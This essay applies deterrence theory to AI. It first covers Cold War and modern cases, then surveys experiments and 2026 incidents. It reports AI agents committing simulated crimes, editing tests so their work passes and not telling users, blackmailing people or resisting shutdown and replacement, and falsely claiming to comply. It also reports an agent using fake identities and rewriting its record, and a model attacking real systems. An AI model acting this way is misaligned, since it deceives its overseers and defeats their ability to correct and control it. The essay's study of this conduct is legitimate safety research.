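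He was more right about this than he knew. The first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. American analysts had assumed it would use plutonium, and mistakenly thought they had found the reactor for it at Baotou. Months after the Lanzhou plant had started production, Johnson himself described it as possibly "incompleteable". A raid on Baotou alone would have missed Lanzhou, the most important plant.

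In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test go ahead, and China exploded the bomb on 16 October. Johnson announced that the United States would still defend its Asian allies, and it soon sent a missile submarine into the Pacific and nuclear-capable bombers to Guam. China has never used a nuclear weapon, and by 1972 it was tacitly allied with the United States against the Soviet Union.

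Deterrence is only one possible reason. China's early arsenal was tiny, its quarrel with Moscow gave it a motive to befriend Washington, and Mao may have wanted the bomb only for protection. Still, the prediction that he could not be deterred looks badly wrong.

Robert Johnson also thought Chinese military policy was essentially prudent, but that judgement proved less accurate. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed and killed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small, disputed river island. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for twenty years and China for five. Gerson (2010) explains in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush as a deterrent. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before, and he wanted to show that China would fight. The Soviet leaders took it as aggression. They apparently struck back two weeks later, and then began to hint that they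 might use nuclear weapons.

China ignored these hints until late August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to an attack on China. Chinese leaders evidently found this more convincing than anything Moscow had told them directly, and they soon agreed to negotiate. But they then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. In October Mao and others fled Beijing, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert, for what Gerson believed in 2010 was the only time. The Soviet threats worked, but they also frightened a nuclear-armed opponent far more than Moscow intended.

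### Saddam Hussein's Iraq

Gavin's *Blasts from the Past* describes the China of 1964 as a "far more terrifying" threat than Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and faults the George W. Bush administration for ignoring what earlier officials had learned. Before the 2003 invasion, Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, had made a careful case for the opposite view. He thought Saddam didn't want to die but judged his chances so badly that he might destroy himself by accident. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt replied that Saddam had gone to war only when he had some reason to expect success, and that American threats had kept him from using chemical weapons in 1991.

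The events of 1991 support Mearsheimer and Walt less clearly than they first seem to. Iraq had used poison gas against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s. In January 1991, with an American-led coalition about to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter, quoted in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, in which President George H. W. Bush threatened Iraq with "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Aziz read the letter and refused to take it back to Baghdad, but Baker also gave him a stronger warning in person about chemical and biological weapons.

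Iraq did not use those weapons, but it set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. The letter had made the same threat about both. Perhaps Saddam believed that the Americans would use nuclear weapons in response to poison gas but not in response to burning oil wells. Or he may have had other reasons for not using the gas.

Baker later said Saddam, after his capture, recalled the warning when interrogators asked him about the weapons. Aziz said it would have been unwise to use them against such an enemy. The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* reports both statements, and also says coalition bombing destroyed much of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons infrastructure. Baker had an interest in believing that his warning worked, and Aziz had an interest in appearing sensible.

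The Iraqi government recorded many of its meetings, and American forces captured the tapes and papers in 2003. David Palkki, who helped run the archive that holds them, used them to test three common explanations for Saddam's restraint (The Washington Institute, *Captured Documents*, 2010).

| Explanation | Palkki's evidence against it as a full explanation |
|---|---|
| Saddam feared nuclear retaliation | He thought the United States might use nuclear weapons over Kuwait anyway, and rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad |
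| He feared the Americans would decide to overthrow him | He believed they had wanted to since the late 1970s |
| The weapons or missiles weren't usable | The head of the programme told him in January 1991 that they were ready, and his missiles were reaching Israel and Saudi Arabia |

Palkki concludes that deterrence succeeded for a combination of reasons. But Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, used captured records to study why Iraq did not use these weapons against Israel, and found that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal part.

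In the first two rows, assurance failed because Saddam expected punishment whatever he did. But the nuclear threat could still have restrained him if he thought that using gas would make a nuclear attack much more likely. The tapes show that he thought such an attack was possible in any case, but not how much more likely he thought gas would make it.

American threats had clearly failed to get Saddam out of Kuwait. Kevin Woods and Amatzia Baram, who spoke on the same panel as Palkki, described how little Saddam knew about his enemies. He ordered his intelligence services to send him information without analysis, and his advisers had learned not to give him bad news. He told his leadership council about the invasion four hours before it began. According to Baram, he expected to fight the Americans to a standstill and thought their dislike of casualties would make them leave early.

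Fear also seems to have contributed. From December 1989 Saddam received reports that Israel was preparing a surprise attack, according to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023). In April 1990 he threatened to use chemical weapons and burn half of Israel. He may have meant this as deterrence, as Mao did at Zhenbao, but to outsiders it sounded as if he wanted a war.

Each side misjudged the other again in 2003. Saddam no longer had stocks of chemical weapons. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that he wanted to escape sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his programmes. He had also left some doubt about what he had, partly to deter Iran, which helped persuade the Americans that he was hiding weapons. He doubted that they would go as far as Baghdad.

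Pollack was therefore right about Saddam's judgement. Pollack's conclusion that deterrence would fail against a nuclear-armed Iraq is harder to test, because Iraq never built a bomb. Palkki thinks Saddam would have pursued bolder policies, especially against Israel, with a bomb as cover. That is a good reason to fear such a leader, but it is a different danger from him launching a nuclear attack that he knew would destroy him.

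### North Korea

A regime's brutality towards its own people is a weak reason to doubt that it can be deterred. H. R. McMaster, then the American national security adviser, gave this reason in August 2017 when he questioned whether classical deterrence theory applied to North Korea. A dictator who starves his subjects may still very much want to stay alive, and the Soviet Union under Stalin was fairly careful to avoid war with the United States even though it was murderous.

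President Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in August 2017 and with total destruction in September. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, tested his most powerful nuclear bomb that month and a new intercontinental missile in November. The threats failed to stop the weapons programme. But North Korea has not invaded the South since the Korean War ended in 1953, and it has never used a nuclear weapon in war.

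North Korea has risked smaller attacks. In 2010 an international inquiry found that a North Korean torpedo had sunk a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors, which North Korea denies. Later that year its artillery killed four people on the island of Yeonpyeong. The government seems to know roughly what would make the United States intervene and to stop short of it. Other things also restrain it, including a much richer South Korea with strong forces of its own, and China, which doesn't want a war on its border.

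Threats have worked poorly against North Korea's nuclear programme because Kim probably fears disarmament more than sanctions or even bombing. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with Western air support overthrew and killed him. For a threat to work, Kim would have to fear the punishment for keeping his weapons more than the risk of being overthrown and killed without them, and an American promise to spare him is unlikely to last longer than one presidency.

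The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 can only have strengthened this view. In June Kim declared that acting as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world (AsiaOne, *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state*, 2026). In November, after ignoring an overture from Trump, he toured nuclear plants and called for more warheads (Euronews, *North Korea's Kim calls for more warheads in tour of nuclear plants*, 2026). He also wanted wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, and blamed American and allied military threats for the expansion (The News International, *Kim Jong Un vows expansion of North Korea's nuclear weapons deployment*, 2026).

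Kim added that he would treat any attempt to deny his country's nuclear status as a declaration of war, according to i24NEWS's *Kim Jong Un calls for wider deployment* (2026). Other governments routinely refuse to recognise that status, and he has not gone to war over it. Like Mao's speech, his threat is poor evidence of what he would do.

A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. Kim's life is one of the few things an enemy can be sure he values, but a threat to kill him early in a war gives him a reason to use his weapons before he loses them. More tactical weapons near the border would also give more officers a chance to make a mistake.

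### Iran and the "martyr state"

Some writers have claimed that Iran's rulers would accept the destruction of their own country to destroy Israel. Michael Oren, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, said that some Israeli experts thought the rulers might sacrifice half their people. People who hold this view point to the young Iranian volunteers who walked into minefields during the 1980s war with Iraq, and to President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's talk of the return of the hidden imam, a messianic figure in Shia Islam. The historian Victor Davis Hanson argued that a head of state who convincingly announced a wish for the apocalypse could get around some traditional rules of deterrence.

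Grotto (2009), in *Is Iran a Martyr State?*, found that the view of Iran as a martyr state had become conventional wisdom through repetition, not evidence. He wrote that no government in recorded history had deliberately followed a policy it knew would directly cause its own destruction (reprinted in Scoblete 2013, *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread*). Anyone who says Iran would be the first therefore needs very good evidence. The American Conservative's *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth* responded to Hanson that the supposed evidence came from the president, who had comparatively little power, since the supreme leader has the final say on foreign policy.

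Iran's conduct before 2026 mostly fits Grotto's view. In 1988 its revolutionary leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, a decision he compared to drinking poison. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops, but it warned the Iraqi government beforehand and killed no Americans. The volunteers in the minefields had shown that the regime would sacrifice other people's lives, but that doesn't mean it would accept its own destruction.

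Grotto's claim depends heavily on the word "knew". Governments have often brought about their own destruction without expecting to, as Saddam's did. So Grotto has a strong answer to those who think Iran's rulers want to be martyrs, but not to those who fear they might cause a catastrophe by mistake.

The war has since raised some doubt about his argument. The opening American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. In June the two sides signed a memorandum meant to end the fighting. By 11 July Trump was declaring the ceasefire over, although talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). In August a senior Iranian official announced a shift to a "fully offensive" policy (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz*,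 2026).

Yet in September Iran made a detailed offer, which was ordinary bargaining by leaders who expected to go on selling oil. It would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and resume nuclear talks within seven days. In return it wanted the United States to lift its naval blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and observe a ceasefire that included Lebanon (PBS News, *Iran has suggested a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

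No deal followed. On 4 December the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said Tehran would make no concessions over the strait, according to Russia's state-owned Sputnik (*Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Three days later Iran's nuclear chief said the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, had not permitted nuclear talks (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran's Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei gives no permission for nuclear talks*). The United States was still blockading Iranian ports, Iran was still claiming attacks on shipping, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had just said there was "no trust" (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

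Iran's leaders could have chosen defiance without wishing for martyrdom, so their defiance doesn't prove that threats don't work on them. They may expect more attacks whether or not they give way, and American and Israeli forces have already carried out the threat that would usually frighten a ruler most. They may also believe that time favours them, because attacks on shipping pushed up oil prices, which Holland and Alashray described as a sensitive matter for Trump before the November elections. And a new leader who surrendered to the governments that killed his father might soon lose power. The war can't settle how a nuclear-armed Iran would behave, because Iran fought it without a bomb.

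### Payne's warning

The strategist Keith Payne has made the best general case for the sceptics. In *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001), he argued that American planners tended to assume that a rational opponent, one who chooses means that suit his ends, would also be reasonable, with ends that an observer finds sensible. They therefore expected any sane leader to respond to a nuclear threat much as they would themselves.

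During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear first strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. According to Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, Castro told him thirty years later that he had expected Cuba to be destroyed. Castro valued his life and country in ordinary times, but he thought an invasion would end his revolution. The threat of annihilation could not deter him at that point because he would have nothing more to lose.

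Payne recommended studying each opponent closely instead of relying on general rules, and building missile defences in case deterrence failed anyway. The first recommendation is sound, and Robert Johnson's work on China shows that it can succeed. But ignorance of an opponent weakens confident claims that he can't be deterred as much as confident claims that he can, and the officials who wanted to bomb China knew less about it than Johnson did.

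### Strange values, poor information and appetite for risk

People call a leader reckless for three largely unrelated reasons. He may want unusual things, be wrong about the facts, or enjoy a gamble. Suppose four leaders are each considering an invasion that really has a 30 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 100, failure is worth -60, and staying at home is worth 15. The table gives the value each leader puts on invading, and he invades if it is above 15.

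| Leader | Penalty of 60 | Penalty doubled to 120 | Penalty of 60, but better defences cut the chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −12 | −54 | −44 |
| Strange values: success is worth 300 to him | 48 | 6 | −24 |
| Poor information: always thinks his chance is 70% | 52 | 34 | 52 |
| Likes risk: gives losses a third of their weight | 16 | 2 | −8 |

Either doubling the penalty or improving the defences stops the leader with strange values and the gambler. Neither measure stops the misinformed leader, because he expects to win and hasn't noticed the defences. But if someone convinced him of the true odds, the original penalty would be more than enough to stop him, since he would value the invasion at −12 like anybody else.

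To deter a leader like Saddam, a state should put most of its effort into making sure he understands and believes the warning. It could send the warning by more than one route, since even a frightening letter has little effect if the foreign minister won't carry it home and no adviser dares to explain it. It could also show him the forces he underrates and use messengers he has some reason to believe. China took the Soviet threats seriously only after hearing about them from the Americans, who were not trying to help Moscow.

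If a leader's values are unusual in what he minds losing, rather than in what he wants to gain, deterring him requires a different threat. A ruler who really didn't mind losing half his people would ignore a threat to his cities, but he might still care about his party's hold on power or the army that keeps him in power. Mao looked forward to a socialist world after a nuclear war, so a war that ended communist rule in China would have defeated his purpose.

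The table oversimplifies the gambler. Many people who like risk are tempted by long odds, and a huge but unlikely penalty may not trouble them much. A smaller, nearly certain penalty should deter them better. Some leaders gamble only because they are losing. If a ruler expects a coup when he retreats, staying at home may be worth −50 to him instead of 15, and even the ordinary leader in the table would then invade. Giving him a way to retreat without losing power could do more to stop him than another threat.

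### Misjudging an unfamiliar opponent

These cases offer only limited reassurance about AI. A government has territory in a known place, and its leaders usually want to live and stay in power. Even a strange or badly informed government is much easier to threaten effectively than an AI system that can copy itself and may not mind being deleted.

The record of mistakes carries over better to AI. American officials overrated Mao's willingness to fight a nuclear war, and then the Soviet Union failed to foresee that he would attack a nuclear superpower over a tiny island. The CIA looked for plutonium while China was enriching uranium. Saddam and the United States misread each other for more than a decade, although both could watch the same television news. People will probably know less about the aims of an AI with alien values, and could easily mistake an alarming statement for a settled intention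 or a quiet record for proof of caution.

Developers could also mistake one kind of recklessness for another. Suppose a coding agent deletes its logs because it wrongly believes nobody keeps a second copy. Its developer might conclude that it has dangerous goals and that penalties don't affect it, when it only thinks it won't get caught. Showing it the second copy could then deter it more than doubling the penalty would. But if the agent deletes the logs because it places enormous value on finishing its task unobserved, seeing the second copy might only teach it to look for one next time.

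## How present AI systems respond to threatened penalties

Researchers can put an AI system in the same situation many times, with and without a threat, and compare what it does, which nobody could do with Mao or Saddam. In experiments using simulated towns, economic games and programming tasks, threats and sanctions have mostly had weak or inconsistent effects. The model that responded most strongly to expected consequences had learned in training to do whatever it believed would score well.

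### A town with and without punishment

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran the most direct test in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They built a simulated town of ten AI agents, modelled on an earlier simulation in which agents running on xAI's Grok had turned violent and all died within four days. They ran all ten agents on a Grok model too, because they wanted the hardest case. Each agent had a written profile, and once every game hour it could move, talk, work, vote or commit one of four crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing or arson.

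Agents also had a score called Influence, which determined their pay. Each act of intimidation, the most common crime, added 80 points to the offender's score, and a proven report subtracted 210.

Study 2 compared four sets of rules, with five runs of three game days each. Under the first, nothing happened to offenders. Under the second, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the chance of proving it matched the rate at which New South Wales police take legal action over such crimes (about 49 per cent for intimidation). Under the third, a digitally signed record of every action made proof certain once somebody reported a crime. Under the fourth, the software blocked all crimes. The agents' prompts accurately described the rules that applied.

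One agent, called Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table also gives the figures without it.

| Rules in Study 2 | Crimes | Crimes by the other nine agents | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, proof uncertain | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, proof certain | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There was more crime with sanctions than without them. But offenders seldom faced a sanction, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and few did.

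Study 3 compared the two systems of sanctions again over two game days, this time letting agents report crimes from anywhere. Agents now reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, 36 of 39 reports were proved, compared with 21 of 50 without it. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median delay before a sanctioned agent offended again was about one game hour. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

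### Why Anchor carried on

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume findings on human deterrence apply to AI agents. They may be right, but Anchor is weak evidence for this. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The sanction took away Influence, which Anchor showed little sign of wanting. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

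In the rule R > qG − pL, Anchor's L was therefore close to zero, or even negative if it welcomed the attention. Ordinary deterrence theory predicts that such a sanction would fail on a person too. A better test would have threatened to deprive Anchor of conflict, for example by confining it to an empty part of town for a day. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes sanctions of this kind, which range from limiting whom an agent may deal with to banning it permanently. It warns that an owner could escape a ban by slightly changing the agent and redeploying it under a new name.

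The sanctions were also too small to make crime unprofitable. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty for intimidation was about 69 Influence when proof was certain and 34 when it was not, both less than the gain of 80. Deterring an agent that wanted only Influence, and had no better option, would have required a chance of punishment above 80/210, or 38 per cent.

But the agents could also gain Influence by working or by hugging someone. When proof was certain, intimidation was worth only 80 − 69 = 11 on average, so any lawful act worth more than 11 would have been a better choice, and an agent that calculated well might have given up crime.

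The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. In Study 2 they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. In Study 3, which had no runs without sanctions, they committed 28 crimes with uncertain proof and 11 with certain proof. The two kinds of sanction in Study 2 produced only 28 proven reports in total, so if anything restrained these agents, it was probably the description of enforcement in the prompt, which would still count as deterrence.

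But these numbers are small, and runs with identical rules varied widely. In the Study 2 runs where proof was certain, total crimes ranged from 2 to 123. All the agents used the same model, a version of Grok that does not reason at length before it answers, so other models might weigh penalties better.

The fourth study in the series gives another reason to doubt that these agents paid attention to how well enforcement worked. It split them among three organisations, and in some runs the organisation that hosted the town secretly protected its own agents. Agents from the other organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none of them. They had suffered more crimes by the second day, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop reporting crimes when their complaints were not upheld.

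The success of blocking is less informative than it looks, because the software makes the blocked crime impossible. All three researchers helped design the blocking system. They disclose this, registered their plans in advance and published every run. Their choices could still have affected how well deterrence compared with blocking. They set the reward for crime high enough to produce at least ten crimes a day without enforcement, and lowered the reward for hugging below the reward for crime. They needed some crime to study, but a larger penalty might have changed the result.

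Blocking also worked only if it covered every crime. In one run of Study 1, the software allowed each crime only a fixed number of times, and agents that reached the limit on intimidation switched to punching.

### Punishment in games between models

Other simulations have had mixed results. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention one in which agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment, though each agent made only one decision. In another, the option to punish helped agents running on one model keep cooperating.

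Economists often study punishment with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping his money. People usually contribute more when they can pay to punish one another.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that adding the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine language models for which the comparison was possible, in one case by 53 per cent of what the players had been given. Agents running on two other models never paid to punish anyone, and their contributions did not change.

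In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment also reduced contributions slightly. One likely reason is that agents often punished the players who had contributed most, although agents running on a larger model tended to punish low contributors. This is a failure of assurance that would discourage people too, since players who expect to be punished for contributing have no reason to contribute. The agents also differed from people in that being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much they punished others in the next.

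### Warnings in a prompt

A warning can also fail because the agent has the wrong idea of what people want. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly, because one of the five tests for each task contradicted its written specification. One task asked for a function that recognises palindromes and ignores punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code that satisfied the faulty one.

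Ozer and Nti expected agents to cheat more when prompts described repeated failure or threatened them with shutdown, and less when prompts said that a human auditor would review every change to a file, as half of them did. Across 600 attempts, neither effect remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses. Two Claude models never cheated, so no warning could have reduced their cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, a Qwen model in 69 per cent and a DeepSeek model in 65 per cent.

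The researchers then added one sentence saying that the specification took priority if a test contradicted it. They tried this on seven models, including two newly added ones that had cheated in 69 and 100 per cent of their earlier attempts. Nobody threatened the models, and none of them cheated in 280 attempts.

Most of the cheating therefore probably came from conflicting instructions, since the original prompt also said that the work would be accepted only if it passed every test. The prospect of an audit would not deter an agent that thought its job was to pass the tests. The conflict does not fully excuse the agents, though, because the three models that cheated recognised it in their reasoning 95 per cent of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27 per cent of the time.

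The warning about the auditor was also a weak threat because it raised p, the chance of being caught, but included no penalty. A stronger test would include a stated penalty for cheating.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for such a test. Ozer and Nti also gave seven models written dilemmas and asked whether they would take a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in one of 700 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it but cheated on most of the programming tasks.

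In an earlier report, Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested whether threatening models or offering to tip them affected their answers to exam-style questions. Overall, neither made a significant difference to how many questions the models got right. This result may not apply to deterring misconduct, because a model that can't solve a physics problem may still be able to refrain from cheating.

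### Threats of replacement and deletion

Models have reacted more strongly to plans to replace them. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in simulated companies, and some blackmailed people or leaked information when they learned that the company was going to replace them. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the models, Claude Opus 4, blackmailed someone in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test.

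The results are hard to interpret as evidence of a wish to survive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that models sometimes argued from the interests of the organisation, not their own. The scenarios also left a harmful act as the only way for the model to achieve its goal, so a model might have chosen blackmail simply to solve the problem it had been given.

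More importantly for deterrence, the experiment tested how models resist a penalty that is already planned, because the company meant to replace the model whatever it did. A deterrent threat would have been to replace the model only if it resorted to blackmail. Without that condition, the model had nothing to gain by behaving well, like the group in the first section that expects the same punishment whether or not it attacks.

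Newer work has the same limitation but covers more situations. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asked an agent to do something against its continued operation, such as shutting down or handing its work to a replacement. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse this in 26 per cent of episodes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

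The agents blocked the requested outcome twice as often when it meant their deletion (24 per cent of episodes) as when it meant only a restriction (12 per cent). So at least some models treat deletion as something to avoid. This may be because they have learned to play a character that fears it, or because it would stop them from finishing their work. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about the reason.

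This fits the earlier worry that an agent which minds deletion will also resist it. Milder penalties aren't always safer, because agents asked to give up access or computing power resisted in 69 per cent of episodes. In 43 per cent of the cases of self-preservation, the agent said that it would comply or already had, but the record of its actions showed that it never did.

Evidence on the effect of the threat itself is mixed. Zhang and colleagues review one study in which removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated covert misbehaviour by one model under a particular prompt, and another in which telling agents they would be permanently terminated had no clear effect on whether they broke a rule to finish a task. Expecting scrutiny did not reliably reduce misbehaviour. In one setting, telling an agent that the user would later read its spreadsheet increased covert misbehaviour by up to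 25 percentage points.

Plain instructions have often worked better than threats, though not perfectly. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 interfered with a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100 (*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*).

### Changing the agent or changing its choice

Unlike a threat, a penalty in training can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't expect the penalty or represent it at all. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that behaviour which scores badly becomes less likely. A plant breeder gets sweeter plants in much the same way, by discarding bitter seedlings.

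A threat does not change a model's weights, so it can work only by changing what the model expects. Anchor could read about its sanctions, but nobody retrained it, so an hour later the same model was choosing again with the same profile.

Training penalties can be very effective. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with simple pricing programs that had learned to keep prices high without any agreement. The researchers changed the learning rule to penalize a program whenever it charged more than the market average. As they increased the penalty, collusion fell almost to nothing.

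A harsher penalty does not always help, however, if somebody has to be motivated to look for misconduct. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. In the simplest version, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when

share of good answers = (C − K) / (C + F)

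share of answers audited = B / D

Here C is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, K is the deduction for each audit, and F is the extra deduction for a false alarm. B is what the solver gains from giving a bad answer, and D is the difference between its reward for a good answer and its score when the auditor catches a bad one.

Suppose C is 4, K is 1, F is 2, B is 1 and D is 4. Then half of the answers are good, and the auditor checks a quarter of them. If the designer makes the penalty harsher, so that D rises to 10, still only half of the answers are good, because the auditor now checks only a tenth of them and this offsets the harsher penalty. Raising C, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 4 to 10 instead increases the share of good answers to 75 per cent.

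This balance is unstable, so agents in training may never settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a third program keep changing both sides' rewards during training. They tested the method on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer, and another could submit a test to expose a mistake.

Over 80 rounds, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 per cent. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor in training, the share stayed at about 60 per cent. On 400 problems from a different collection, the solver gave wrong answers 57 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it also declined to answer much more often than that solver and solved fewer problems.

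Part of what the solver had learned was to give no answer when it was likely to be wrong, which is useful if wrong answers do a lot of harm. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck. They use the language of deterrence, but they use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. Their results do not show that the finished model would respond to a warning about an auditor.

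### Models that follow the grader

Training can, however, produce a model that responds to expected rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A model that seeks a high score and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, rewards the intended behaviour.

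To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The documents for the other copy said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task, even though it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

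| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise nearly 90 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. Believing that honesty would score well stopped it from doing so in most cases, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, had similar results.

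This is the best evidence so far that expected consequences can restrain a language model. Unlike in the prompt experiments, the researchers changed what the model believed instead of telling it something it might dismiss as a test. They changed its beliefs about the score, which its training had rewarded. For Anchor, by contrast, losing Influence was unrelated to anything the model had been trained to obtain.

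The researchers also tested whether the model would follow the grader's preferences when they conflicted with those of users or with an invented European law, this time over harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average, the model became more likely during training to favor the grader over both. A fictional law about quotation marks is a weak test of legal deterrence, but the result suggests that a law may have little direct effect on such a model unless the model thinks that obeying it affects its score.

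Restraint of this kind may not last. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which pleases graders to serve some other goal has no reason to continue once the graders can no longer affect that goal. Such a model would be deterred only temporarily. Even a model that wanted a high score for its own sake might behave quite differently when it thought nobody was scoring it.

The finding concerns particular versions of one model, mostly on coding tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain in some of them. Models with safety training may behave differently. But the method also detected the effects of deliberately training models to cheat. After this training, an open OpenAI model shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to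 15.

### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules, including the attack on Hugging Face, and compared the records with theories of human crime. Classical deterrence requires an offender to anticipate a sanction, and they found that this had "no referent in the record".

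That is weaker evidence against deterrence than it sounds. The agents faced no sanctions themselves, since the consequences fell on developers, their partners and the victims. The collection also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it would leave out any agent that considered breaking a rule but held back to avoid a penalty.

Some agents reacted to scrutiny. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent used fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve its code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The risk of discovery evidently affected its plans, though it may have been trying only to finish the task, not to avoid punishment.

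This resembles restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. For example, a drug dealer might start selling indoors after a police raid. Lemieux and Abouzeid think the analogy is useful for AI training, where penalising the visible signs of misconduct can hide it without ending it. They don't claim that a model and a drug dealer avoid punishment for the same reason.

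In one reported incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised during a security exercise that it had reached a real company's systems, but took its ability to reach them as permission to attack. Information about what was allowed seems to have helped, because the model attacked significantly less often in later tests where Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised.

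## How far evidence about people carries over to AI

Saddam Hussein's restraint with poison gas can teach an AI developer something only if AI systems resemble dictators in whatever made the threat work. Two arguments draw opposite conclusions from the human history. The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. Many officials and scholars thought that nobody could deter suicide attackers, terrorist groups or certain hostile governments.
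2. Threats and defences restrained many of them all the same.
3. AI systems with strange values are like these people in the ways that made deterrence work.
4. So threats and defences will probably restrain many such AI systems too.

The pessimistic argument starts from the failures:

1. People often fail to deter other people, although they share a biology with them.
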